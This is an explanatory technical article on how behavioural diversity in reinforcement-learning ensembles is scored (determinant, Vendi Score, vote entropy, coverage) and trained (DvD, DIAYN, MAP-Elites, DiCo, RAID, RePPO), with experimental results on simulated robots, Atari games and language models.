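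SND can still detect differences between agents that the return doesn't reflect. In another of their experiments, two robots had to travel north at a set distance from each other, and one of them could shield the other from wind. During a windy phase of training, they learned to fly one behind the other. After the wind stopped, they earned the same reward as robots sharing a single policy, but they kept the formation, so their SND stayed higher than before the wind. When the wind returned, they earned the maximum reward at once. This is only one task, and it was designed so that different roles would help. When Bettini and colleagues used a method called DiCo to fix SND during training on a rowing task, setting it above the ideal value made the team perform worse.

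### Four policies with the same average

Two ensembles can have the same mean distance even though most people would call one more diverse than the other. Suppose that similarity runs from 0 to 1 and distance is one minus similarity. One ensemble of four policies consists of two pairs of clones, with similarity 1 within a pair and 0 between pairs. Another has four different policies, and any two of them have similarity 1/3. The first ensemble has two distances of 0 and four of 1, and the second has six of 2/3, so both means are 2/3.

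The full tables of similarities do distinguish them:

$$K_{\text{pairs}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
K_{\text{spread}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\\\tfrac13&1&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\\\tfrac13&\tfrac13&1&\tfrac13\\\tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two scores use the eigenvalues of such a matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales a vector without changing its direction. $K_{\text{pairs}}$ multiplies $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ by 2, and $(1,-1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,-1)$ by 0, so its eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0. $K_{\text{spread}}$ multiplies $(1,1,1,1)$ by $1+3\times\tfrac13=2$. It multiplies $(1,-1,0,0)$ and two other independent vectors whose entries sum to zero by $1-\tfrac13=\tfrac23$, so its eigenvalues are 2, $\tfrac23$, $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac23$.

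The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues:

$$\det K_{\text{pairs}}=2\times2\times0\times0=0,\qquad \det K_{\text{spread}}=2\times\left(\tfrac23\right)^3\approx0.59.$$

The Vendi Score instead divides the eigenvalues by the number of members, so that they add up to 1, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

For the pairs, the $\lambda_i$ are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, so the entropy is $\log 2$ and the score is 2. For the spread ensemble, the $\lambda_i$ are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so the entropy is $\tfrac12\log2+\tfrac12\log6=\tfrac12\log12$ and the score is $\sqrt{12}\approx3.46$.

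### The determinant and DvD

If each member is drawn as an arrow of length 1, the determinant is the squared volume of the solid that the arrows span. Two identical arrows flatten the solid, so a single clone reduces the score to 0. This makes the determinant a poor summary of a finished ensemble, since nine distinct policies plus a copy of one of them score the same as ten identical policies. The determinant also never rises when a member is added. If every pair of members has a similarity of 1/3, it is 0.89 for two members, 0.74 for three and 0.59 for four, so it cannot rank ensembles of different sizes.

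As a training signal for a fixed number of members, the same severity is useful. Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on it called DvD (Diversity via Determinants). They represent each policy by the actions it takes in a sample of states and convert the distance between two such lists into a similarity with the same kind of kernel as in MMD. In the form that *Phasic Diversity Optimization for Population-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives, DvD maximises

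$$J=(1-\lambda)\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i+\lambda\det K,$$

where $R_i$ is the return of member $i$ and $\lambda$ is the weight on diversity.

Parker-Holder and colleagues show why they prefer the determinant to the mean distance with a small task that has exactly five optimal policies. Written as points, four of them are the corners of a square, $(\pm1,\pm1)$, and the fifth is its centre. The mean distance among the five is 1.93. Replacing the centre with a second copy of a corner raises the mean to 2.05, so a method that maximises mean distance would discard an optimal policy. The same replacement lowers the determinant from 0.54 to 0 with a kernel of width 1. They also prove that, in any small finite task with at least $n$ optimal policies, diversity can be weighted so that only $n$ distinct optimal policies maximise the objective.

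The proof does not specify that weight, so DvD adjusts it during training. At each step, it chooses between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=0.5$. For each option, it keeps a distribution over the probability that the return will rise under that option. It samples from each distribution, uses the option with the higher sample, and updates that option's distribution according to whether the return rose. This procedure, Thompson sampling, keeps trying both options but increasingly favours the one that has raised the return more often. It assumes each option's success rate is constant, although the benefit of diversity probably changes during training.

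Parker-Holder and colleagues tested DvD in 2020, mostly with evolution strategies (ES), which randomly perturb a policy's weights and move them towards the perturbations that did well. They compared it with plain ES and with NSR-ES, which rewards a policy for its average distance from the others. In a task where a wall stood between the agent and its goal, DvD found the way round in all ten runs, while the other two methods typically got stuck at the wall. When simulated robots were rewarded for running either forwards or backwards, DvD's three members learned both. On four ordinary tasks with less need for variety, NSR-ES failed to learn, while DvD performed similarly to plain ES. Fixing $\lambda$ at 0.5 made DvD worse in all five environments they tried.

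They also trained a simulated humanoid with TD3, an algorithm that learns from value estimates. The median return of the best agent over seven runs was 6,091 for DvD's five members, 5,654 for five members without the diversity term and 5,727 for a single agent. Standing still earns about 5,000. DvD's gain over both is statistically significant. Five members without the diversity term did no better than one agent, so the gain doesn't come from the number of members alone.

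These results support DvD as a whole more than they support the determinant. NSR-ES uses a different diversity score from DvD, but it also updates its members one at a time, while DvD updates them together. Bettini and colleagues also object that DvD compares policies in randomly sampled states where they may never have trained. They describe the score as the determinant of a distance matrix, but DvD uses a similarity matrix. The distinction matters because two policies at distance 1 have a distance matrix with determinant $-1$.

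### The Vendi Score as a number of behaviours

Friedman and Dieng borrowed the idea behind *The Vendi Score* (2022) from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of species. The score is 1 if all $n$ members are identical and $n$ if they are completely dissimilar. A set with a score of $v$ is as diverse as $v$ completely dissimilar items (*Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, 2025), so the spread ensemble above is as diverse as about three and a half completely dissimilar policies. *VendiRL* (2025) applies the score to the skills of reinforcement-learning agents.

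A clone changes the score by changing the proportion of policies in each group. An always-left policy and an always-right policy together score 2. Adding a second always-left policy changes the eigenvalues from 1/2 and 1/2 to 2/3 and 1/3, which lowers the score to 1.89. As with mean distance, adding a clone to the rarer group raises the score.

Someone who only wants to know how many routes are available can reduce this effect. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the score to

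$$\mathrm{Vendi}_q=\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)},$$

where the original score is the limit as $q$ approaches 1. Low values of $q$ make the score more sensitive to rare features and high values to common ones, as *Vendi Information Gain* (2025) explains. The two pairs of clones score 2 at every order. The spread ensemble scores 4 at order 0, 3.46 at order 1, 3 at order 2 and 2 at order infinity, where it is indistinguishable from the pairs.

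The order-0 score is the number of eigenvalues above zero, so adding a clone never changes it. But any difference, however slight, adds a full new behaviour to the score. Two policies with similarity 0.99 score 2 at order 0 and only 1.03 at order 1.

### Counting votes and filling cells

Vote entropy applies the ecologists' formula to the members' choices in a single state. If $p_a(s)$ is the share of members that choose action $a$ in state $s$, it is

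$$H(s)=-\sum_a p_a(s)\log_2 p_a(s),$$

which one then averages over states. It is zero when all members agree and largest when they split evenly. It suits ensembles that vote on each action, and it is cheap, because nobody has to compare pairs. In a single state, it is the logarithm of the Vendi Score for a kernel that equals 1 for the same action and 0 for different ones.

With two actions, vote entropy cannot exceed 1 bit, however large the ensemble. It also does not depend on which member cast which vote. Suppose four members each go left or right at two junctions in a row. In one ensemble, two members go left both times and two go right both times. In another, each member takes a different one of the four possible routes. Both ensembles split evenly at each junction, so both score 1 bit, even though the first uses two routes and the second uses four.

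Coverage comes from quality-diversity search, which divides the space of possible behaviours into cells and keeps at most one policy per cell in an archive. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a policy. It rises when a new member's behaviour falls in an empty cell, so adding a clone leaves it unchanged. However, coverage also depends on where the cell boundaries lie. Two nearly identical policies fill two cells if a boundary separates them, and two quite different policies fill only one if they fall in the same large cell.

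Coverage also depends on the number of cells in the grid. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods whose archives range from 1,024 to 10,000 cells. An ensemble of 32 policies could fill at most 3.1% of the smallest archive and 0.32% of the largest, even if all its members behaved differently.

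### When an unusual member is useless

The following table compares three ways of adding a member to an ensemble of two policies, always-left and always-right, which each have a return of 1. The new member is a second always-left policy, a policy that reaches the goal through a new middle corridor, or a policy that stands still at the junction and earns a return of 0. The two always-left policies are identical, and all other pairs have similarity 0. Each route has its own cell, as does standing still.

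| Score | Original pair | Plus a clone | Plus a new route | Plus a useless member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Determinant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vendi Score | 2 | 1.89 | 3 | 3 |
| Vote entropy at the junction | 1 bit | 0.92 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Cells filled | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Quality-weighted Vendi Score | 2 | 1.89 | 3 | 2 |

Only the quality-weighted Vendi Score distinguishes the new route from the policy that stands still. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (Nguyen and Dieng, 2024) introduced this score, which multiplies the Vendi Score by the members' mean quality. In reinforcement learning, that is usually their mean return. The QD Score, which *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) also uses, adds up the qualities of all the policies in an archive.

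Weighting by quality can still reward adding a useless member. Four copies of always-left have a Vendi Score of 1 and a mean return of 1. Adding the policy that stands still raises the Vendi Score to 1.65 and lowers the mean return to 0.8, so their product rises from 1 to 1.32 even though the added policy has a return of 0.

The product also depends on where zero falls on the return scale. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* notes that the mean quality must not be negative, but the choice of zero can affect the ranking even when returns are positive. An ensemble with a mean return of 1 and a Vendi Score of 3 gets 3, and one with a mean return of 4 and a Vendi Score of 1 gets 4. Adding 10 to every return changes these scores to 33 and 14, which reverses the order although no policy has changed.

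Hedayatian and colleagues therefore discard every policy whose return is below 10% of the best policy's on the same task before they score the rest. For a four-legged robot, they raised the threshold to 25%, because policies that stood still with various feet on the ground passed the 10% threshold on the reward for not falling over. Without any filter, two archive methods had far higher Vendi Scores on this robot than RePPO, the training method Hedayatian and colleagues propose.

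The results for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, show how the product trades return against diversity. The descriptor is the share of time each foot touches the ground. DCRL-ME is one of the archive methods.

| Method | Policies kept | Mean return | Vendi Score | Quality-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 32 | 9,125 | 1.04 | 9,454 |
| RePPO | 30 | 4,419 | 6.02 | 26,571 |
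| DCRL-ME | 1,024 | 4,471 | 5.55 | 24,801 |

By this measure, 32 independent runs produced practically one behaviour, and an archive with 1,024 usable policies contained fewer effective behaviours than RePPO's 30. RePPO had the highest combined score, but its mean return was less than half that of independent training. The value of this trade-off depends on the purpose. RePPO is slightly worse for someone who needs one fast runner, since its best policy had a return of 9,536, compared with 10,185 for the best independent policy.

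### Scores are estimates

All of these scores depend on how the distances are computed. Hedayatian and colleagues compute similarity with the same kernel as in MMD, using descriptors scaled between $-1$ and 1 and a width $\sigma$ with $\sigma^2=0.5$. Two policies whose descriptors are 1 apart then have a Vendi Score of 1.87. With a $\sigma$ ten times smaller the score is 2.00, and with one ten times larger it is 1.03. A Vendi Score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its kernel, and scores with different kernels are not comparable. Parker-Holder and colleagues tried six kernels in DvD and usually obtained similar returns, but similar returns do not make the scores comparable.

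The number of episodes matters too, because copies of one random policy can look different when each is measured on a single episode. Hedayatian and colleagues run every control policy for 256 new episodes after training and average its descriptors before comparing it with others.

Evaluating the policies again also removes a bias towards lucky ones. Suppose 100 policies, each with a true average return of 100, compete for one archive cell on the basis of a single trial each. If the returns from single trials are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the winner's recorded return will be about 125, but its next trials will average 100. Luck can also put a policy in the wrong cell, which inflates coverage.

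A score for a few training results is an uncertain guide to what the method usually produces, even if each member is measured perfectly. For example, *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of web designs, reports an order-2 Vendi Score of 12.0 for 73 sites, with a 95% jackknife interval from 9.1 to 15.0. The jackknife recomputes the score with one site left out at a time. The paper avoids the ordinary bootstrap, which draws a new sample with replacement, because the repeats lower the score. Ten draws with replacement from ten entirely different policies would contain 6.5 distinct ones on average.

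In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024) measured how much a single policy's return varies from one episode to the next on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and HalfCheetah. They ran each policy 256 times under several kinds of noise, such as errors in its actions or observations. They measured spread by the median absolute deviation of the returns, which is the typical distance from the median. The policies came from standard training algorithms, not from quality-diversity archives, so the results bear on archives only indirectly.

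On Ant with noisy actions, the deviation was 108 for TD3 and 119 for SAC, which also learns from value estimates, but only 0.9 for evolution strategies. Flageat and colleagues conclude that evolution strategies give more reproducible policies. Their HalfCheetah results are less clear, since with noisy actions the deviation was 182 for evolution strategies and 139 for TD3. A version of evolution strategies that also rewarded consistent returns did better than the plain version under every kind of noise on both robots.

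They then measured behaviour by comparing the foot contacts in every pair of a policy's 256 episodes. On Ant, the differences between algorithms were similar to those in returns, but plain evolution strategies had a weaker advantage on other tasks. So a policy's return can be a poor guide to how consistently it behaves.

The median absolute deviation also misses some inconsistency that an archive's user would care about. Flageat and colleagues motivate their work with a robot that cooks an excellent breakfast on 85% of days and burns the eggs on the rest. If the good breakfasts are all equally good, the deviation is 0, because more than half of the returns equal the median. For behaviour, they apply the same formula to the distances between episodes. A policy that chose at random among three equally different gaits would also score 0, since about two thirds of those distances would be identical.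 The average distance between episodes would be above 0 for this policy, and comparing that average with the distance between members would show how much of an ensemble's apparent diversity is variation within its policies.

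## How are policies trained to behave differently?

The easiest way to build an ensemble is to train the same algorithm several times, but whether the resulting policies behave differently depends mostly on the task.

### Differences nobody asks for

Independent training runs start from different random weights and take different random actions, so they gather different experience. If the ensemble's members share a store of data, the builder can also give each member a different random sample of it. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws with replacement as many items for each member as the store holds. Each member then sees about 63% of the distinct items, and any two members have about 40% of the store in common.

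These accidents can determine which solution a run reaches when several are about equally good, but they rarely prevent it from reaching one that is clearly better. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game EA SPORTS NHL 26. They repeated the training 20 times with different seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. Nine runs ended with a snap shot from the left side of the goal, and the other 11 with a backhand shot from the right.

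Hedayatian and colleagues found even less variety when they trained 32 independent policies on each of four simulated robots with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). This standard algorithm makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and limits the size of each change. The Vendi Scores were between 1.04 and 1.28, so each set contained little more than one effective behaviour. Eight independent policies had higher Vendi Scores on two Atari games, with 2.46 on Asterix and 2.30 on Ms. Pac-Man. Hedayatian and colleagues attribute this to the games' symmetry, since playing on the left scores as well as playing on the right.

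Hussing and colleagues, by contrast, saw three ordinary runs on a running task begin with three different movements. The two findings are compatible because Hedayatian and colleagues' descriptor records only how often each foot touches the ground over a whole episode, and a hop at the start hardly changes that.

### Rewarding recognisable behaviour

DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues introduced in *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018), trains members to be easy to tell apart. It uses one policy network with an extra input $z$, the number of a "skill", so each value of $z$ gives one member. A second network, the discriminator, looks at a state and estimates the probability $q(z\mid s)$ that skill $z$ was acting. In each round, DIAYN draws a skill at random, runs it for an episode, trains the discriminator to guess the skill from the visited states, and rewards the skill in each state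 with

$$r_z(s)=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill. With one skill for each corridor in the two-corridor task, the reward at the junction is 0, since both skills pass through it and the discriminator can only guess. Inside a corridor that only one skill uses, the reward is $\log 2$, or 1 bit.

This reward comes from a bound on the mutual information between skills and states, which is how much seeing a state reduces uncertainty about the skill:

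$$I(S;Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big].$$

The true probability $p(z\mid s)$ is unknown, so DIAYN replaces it with the discriminator's estimate. The error this causes is a KL divergence, which is never negative:

$$I(S;Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big]+\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_z(s)\big].$$

Training the discriminator tightens the bound, and training the skills raises it. For the always-left and always-right pair, the mutual information is 0.5 bits, because half of all steps reveal the skill completely and the other half reveal nothing. This equals the part of the entropy that De Paola and colleagues attribute to the difference between agents. DIAYN also rewards random actions, so each skill stays as varied as it can while remaining recognisable.

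DIAYN's reward stops growing once the discriminator can identify the policy with certainty. Two policies that follow corridors a metre apart therefore get as much reward as two that follow corridors 100 metres apart. Policies that press different buttons with the same effect get no reward for the difference, because the discriminator's only input is the state. The reward also doesn't depend on the task, so a policy that leaves a robot lying on its back can get as much as one that makes it walk. Kumar and colleagues' SMERL therefore gives the DIAYN reward only to policies whose task return is already close to the best.

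### Keeping the best policy of each kind

MAP-Elites, the best-known quality-diversity algorithm, doesn't reward difference at all. It gets variety from the rule for which policies to keep:

1. Choose a behaviour descriptor and divide its range into cells.
2. Run some random policies and put each into the cell that matches its behaviour.
3. Pick a stored policy at random, copy it, and change the copy's weights slightly or mix them with those of another stored policy.
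4. Run the copy, and record its return and its descriptor.
5. Store the copy if its cell is empty. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever policy has the higher return. Then go back to step 3.

A policy competes only with others in its own cell, so nobody has to decide how to weigh diversity against return. A policy that makes a robot hop with a return of 300 is kept alongside one that makes it run with a return of 9,000, and small changes to the hopping policy may later produce one that hops much faster.

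Archive methods can need a lot of computation and storage. Random changes rarely improve a large network, so newer versions replace some of them with gradient steps. In Hedayatian and colleagues' comparison, PGA-ME made 300 new policies per round, half by mixing pairs of stored policies and half by taking 100 gradient steps towards a higher return. Storage grows with the number of cells. Their Atari policies have 1.69 million weights each, so an archive of 1,000 would hold 1.69 billion. RefQD, the archive method they ran on Atari, reduces this by storing only the last layer separately for each cell and sharing the rest. Its usable policies averaged 485 points in the game Seaquest, compared with 1,469 for eight independent PPO policies.

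### When a diversity bonus rewards failure

A more direct approach adds a weighted diversity score to the return. DvD uses the determinant as this score. A bad policy can then beat a good one if its diversity bonus is large enough. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a single decision among three actions, where A and B earn 1 and C earns 0. The diversity score in this example is how often several actions drawn from one policy differ.

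The table compares five policies under three bonuses. One multiplies each action's reward by the share of other draws that differ from it. The other two add a weighted version of that share to the reward.

| Policy | Mean reward | Reward × difference | Reward + 0.5 × difference | Reward + 2 × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A 90%, C 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.26 |
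| A 50%, C 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| A 42%, B 42%, C 17% | 0.83 | 0.49 | 1.15 | 2.08 |

Multiplying the reward by the bonus correctly gives the even mixture of A and B the highest score. But it also scores a policy that fails half the time above one that always succeeds, so training that starts near "always A" can make the policy worse at first. If the bonus is instead added to the reward with weight 2, the highest-scoring policy chooses the useless action one time in six.

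A weight of 0.5 works here only because it suits these rewards. If B earned 0.95 instead of 1, the best policy would choose only A at weights below 0.025 and would begin to choose C at weights above 0.975. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 would raise both limits a hundredfold. For this reason, GX-Chen and colleagues warn that added bonuses need extensive tuning.

### Constraining the return, or the difference

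A constraint states the acceptable loss directly. Training maximises the diversity $D$ of the ensemble $\Pi$ among policies whose return stays near the best known return $R^*$:

$$\max_{\Pi}\,D(\Pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(\pi_i)\ge\kappa R^*\ \text{ for every member } i.$$

With $\kappa=0.9$, no member may lose more than 10%, whatever the units of $D$. In the three-action example, this limits C to 10% of choices. The most diverse policy would still choose C 10% of the time, and A and B 45% each, so the constraint limits the loss but doesn't eliminate it.

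In practice, the algorithm usually turns the constraint back into a weighted sum,

$$D(\Pi)+\sum_i\mu_i\big(R(\pi_i)-\kappa R^*\big),$$

and adjusts each weight $\mu_i\ge0$ during training. The weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while member $i$ falls short of the limit and shrinks towards zero while it exceeds it. DOMiNO controls its trade-off in this way, as Fuchs and colleagues explain.

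The limit depends on where zero lies on the return scale, as does the quality-weighted Vendi Score. In DvD's humanoid experiment, a robot that stood still would have satisfied a constraint set at 80% of the median best return.

Training can also maximise return under a constraint on how different the policies must be. SIPO requires a minimum distance from earlier policies. For the hockey game, Fuchs and colleagues' method, RAID, uses a rule that game testers can understand. It trains agents one after another, and a goal earns no reward if an earlier agent used the same type of shot from within two metres of the same spot. The earlier agents stay fixed, so what counts as different doesn't change while a new agent trains.

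The first ten agents in each of two RAID runs found both strategies from the independent runs and eight more. Training ten agents took 14 hours on one computer. When Fuchs and colleagues first showed RAID's results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The agents also learned different approaches to the goal, although the rule applies only to the shot. Two shot from almost the same position but skated there from opposite sides, which suited their different shot types.

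Constraints can also keep members similar. Coupled Policy Optimization, the leader-and-followers method by Shitanda and colleagues, keeps the followers close enough to the leader that the leader can learn from their data.

### Setting diversity to a chosen value

Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduce a method for teams of robots that needs neither a bonus nor a changed reward. DiCo (Diversity Control) builds the required diversity into the policies themselves. Each robot's output for an observation $o$ is the sum of a part that all robots share and a part of its own:

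$$\pi_i(o)=\pi_h(o)+\frac{\mathrm{SND}_{\mathrm{des}}}{\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}}\,\pi_{h,i}(o).$$

Here $\mathrm{SND}_{\mathrm{des}}$ is the chosen diversity, and $\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}$ is the diversity of the individual parts before scaling. Both are values of System Neural Diversity, the mean Wasserstein distance between pairs of policies.

Suppose the shared part steers 10 degrees right, and the individual parts of two robots add $-2$ and $+4$ degrees. The individual parts are 6 degrees apart. If the chosen diversity is 12 degrees, DiCo doubles them to $-4$ and $+8$, and the robots steer 6 and 18 degrees right. This works because the shared part shifts every policy equally, so the distances between policies depend only on the individual parts and double when those parts do. With a chosen diversity of 0, all the robots follow the shared policy.

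The guarantee is exact only if $\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}$ is exact. DiCo estimates it from the observations in each training batch and smooths the estimate over time. In a test with two robots that had to reach different goals, the measured diversity matched each chosen value throughout training. The chosen value sets only the average diversity over observations, so two robots can act identically almost everywhere and very differently in a few places. This is useful because a task may need different behaviour only at a fork.

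DiCo doesn't determine how much diversity a task needs. Bettini and colleagues suggest repeating the training with several levels of diversity, or choosing one from knowledge of the task. A poor choice can make the team perform worse even though the reward function is unchanged, as happened in the rowing task when the level was too high.

### Deriving a reward from a diversity objective

RePPO (Repulsive Population Policy Optimization), from Hedayatian and colleagues' preprint of October 2026, trains all the members of an ensemble at once and gives each one a reward that depends on the others. Let $f_k$ be the return of member $k$ and $b_k$ its behaviour descriptor. The starting point is the objective

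$$S=\sum_k f_k-\sum_{i<j}\sqrt{f_if_j}\;e_{ij},\qquad e_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|b_i-b_j\|^2}{\ell^2}\right).$$

The overlap $e_{ij}$ is 1 for two members with the same descriptor and falls towards 0 as their descriptors move apart, at a rate set by $\ell$. If two members each have a return of 1, $S=2$ when they are very different and $S=1$ when they are identical, the same as for one member alone.

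To improve $S$, training needs its gradient, which is the direction in which to change each member's network weights $\theta_k$. Only $f_k$ and the overlaps that involve member $k$ depend on $\theta_k$. For each other member $i$, the product and chain rules give

$$\nabla\big[\sqrt{f_kf_i}\,e_{ki}\big]=\tfrac12\sqrt{\tfrac{f_i}{f_k}}\,e_{ki}\,\nabla f_k-\frac{2\sqrt{f_kf_i}}{\ell^2}\,e_{ki}\,(\nabla b_k)^{\top}(b_k-b_i).$$

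Subtracting these terms from $\nabla f_k$ and collecting what belongs together gives

$$\nabla S=W_k\nabla f_k+(\nabla b_k)^{\top}c_k,$$

$$W_k=1-\tfrac12\sum_{i\ne k}\sqrt{\tfrac{f_i}{f_k}}\,e_{ki},\qquad c_k=\sum_{i\ne k}\frac{2\sqrt{f_kf_i}}{\ell^2}\,e_{ki}\,(b_k-b_i).$$

The number $W_k$ is the weight on the member's own return. The vector $c_k$ points away from members that behave similarly, and those with high returns count more.

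The difficulty is $\nabla b_k$. Behaviour depends on how the environment responds, and the algorithm cannot differentiate through the environment. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO get round this for returns, because they can estimate from episodes alone how to increase the expected total of any per-step reward. RePPO therefore requires a descriptor that is itself a total of per-step signals $m$, for example $+1$ when a foot touches the ground and $-1$ when it doesn't:

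$$b_k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t m(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

For a fixed $c_k$, the quantity $c_k^{\top}b_k$ is then the expected return under the reward $c_k^{\top}m$. The gradient of $S$ for member $k$ is therefore exactly the policy gradient for the shaped reward

$$\tilde r_k(s,a)=W_k\,r(s,a)+c_k^{\top}m(s,a).$$

Suppose two members both have a return of 1, their descriptors are 0.3 and 0.1, and $\ell^2=0.1$. Their overlap is 0.67, so $W_k$ is 0.66 for both. The member at 0.3 receives $0.66\,r+2.7\,m$, which encourages it to keep its foot on the ground more. The other receives $0.66\,r-2.7\,m$. These weights change as the two move apart, so the algorithm has to recompute them after each round. Two members with identical descriptors don't push each other apart until some accidental difference arises, because $b_k-b_i$ is zero.

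### Why RePPO doesn't follow the exact gradient

The exact reward causes problems when $W_k$ is negative. If $n$ members have the same behaviour and the same return, $W_k=1-(n-1)/2$, which is 0 for three members and $-14.5$ for 32. The objective subtracts an overlap for every pair, and 32 identical members form 496 pairs, so lowering their returns raises $S$. Members often behave alike early in training, and the exact reward then rewards them for lowering their returns.

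Hedayatian and colleagues tried the exact coefficient $W_k$ on a simulated humanoid, and training collapsed in all three runs. The best policy had a mean return of 282, compared with 8,336 for the practical version. Members learned to fall over immediately, and PPO could not recover. RePPO therefore fixes $W_k$ at 1 and keeps only the push away from the other members.

Several smaller changes stabilise the push. Returns can be negative, which would make the square roots undefined, so RePPO subtracts the worst member's return from each one. It smooths the returns and descriptors over many episodes and considers only the eight nearest members. It also puts the task and behaviour signals on a common scale and caps the total weight on behaviour. With returns in the thousands, the formula for $c_k$ gives such large values that the cap probably applies most of the time. The other members then mainly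 determine the direction of the push rather than its strength.

After these changes, RePPO no longer maximises $S$, so the derivation explains the form of its reward but doesn't guarantee a good ensemble, which has to be tested experimentally. On the humanoid, raising the cap from 0.1 to 1 increased the Vendi Score from 3.92 to 6.33, while the mean return stayed between about 5,700 and 6,200. Raising it further to 8 increased the Vendi Score only to 6.70, while the mean return fell to 4,691.

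### RePPO on robots and Atari games

The fairest comparison is with independent PPO, which uses the same settings without the push for diversity. Each robot ensemble had 32 members, and the descriptor again recorded foot contact. The robots' mean returns and Vendi Scores cover only the policies that passed the quality filter. Each Atari ensemble had eight members, and the descriptor mostly recorded where on the screen the agent played.

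| Task | Mean return, independent | Mean return, RePPO | Vendi Score, independent | Vendi Score, RePPO | Best return, independent | Best return, RePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,683 | 3,011 | 1.10 | 1.82 | 4,339 | 4,090 |
| Humanoid | 6,744 | 6,130 | 1.28 | 6.38 | 8,601 | 8,190 |
| Walker2D | 6,191 | 4,035 | 1.15 | 4.59 | 7,624 | 7,764 |
| Boxing | 93 | 91 | 1.72 | 2.96 | 96 | 98 |
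| Asterix | 2,945 | 2,939 | 2.46 | 4.01 | 3,352 | 3,426 |
| Seaquest | 1,469 | 1,855 | 1.50 | 4.33 | 1,907 | 3,382 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,215 | 2,088 | 2.30 | 3.38 | 2,730 | 2,588 |

On the robots, pushing policies to differ lowered the mean return by 9% to 35%, and by over half on HalfCheetah. Unusual patterns of foot contact often slow the gait. In the Atari games, the mean return changed little except in Seaquest, where it rose. Archive methods did better than RePPO in some respects. DCRL-ME had a higher Vendi Score on Walker2D, at 5.21, and PPGA found the fastest humanoid, with a return of 9,907.

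RePPO's training pushes apart the same descriptors that the Vendi Score uses, so its higher scores show that the training works as intended, but not that the extra behaviours are useful.

Seaquest is better evidence of a benefit. The player steers a submarine, and every independent policy stayed near the sea floor. RePPO's descriptor included depth, so the push moved some members into shallower water. In four of the five runs, the ensemble's best policy ended up just below the surface, where it outscored every independent policy. In the other three games, the best policies were about as good with the push as without it. The gain in Seaquest also depended on a designer's choice to include depth in the descriptor, and depth happened to matter for the score.

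### RePPO on language models

Hedayatian and colleagues also trained ensembles of five language models to solve mathematics problems. Each member was a small set of weights added to a shared model, either Qwen3-1.7B or Granite-4.1-3B. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The descriptor measured how much a solution used program code, explicit checks, mathematical notation and formatting such as lists. Wrong answers counted as neutral in style, so the style of its wrong answers could not make a member distinctive.

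Accuracy in the table is the share of sampled answers that were correct on three sets of test problems. The last column shows how often a simple classifier identified which member wrote a solution; guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Vendi Score | Author identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, independent | 0.423 | 1.04 | 41% |
| Qwen3, RePPO | 0.413 | 1.85 | 82% |
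| Granite, independent | 0.560 | 1.03 | 53% |
| Granite, RePPO | 0.550 | 2.57 | 81% |

The members became much easier to tell apart, and accuracy fell by one percentage point with each model. Most of the drop came from a single member of each ensemble. The results have no standard errors, so it's unclear whether the drop would recur. Prompting the untrained Qwen3 model for different styles was a poor substitute, since accuracy fell from 0.320 to about 0.275 and the Vendi Score reached only 1.11.

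The extra diversity did not help the ensembles solve more problems. With eight attempts per member, 40 in total, the Qwen3 ensembles solved 71.5% of the problems with RePPO and 71.3% without it. The Granite ensembles solved 79.1% with it and 79.3% without it. On a sample problem about seating children in a row, every Qwen3 member used the same argument, and the solutions differed only in presentation. Members that had learned different ways of reasoning might have solved problems that the others missed.

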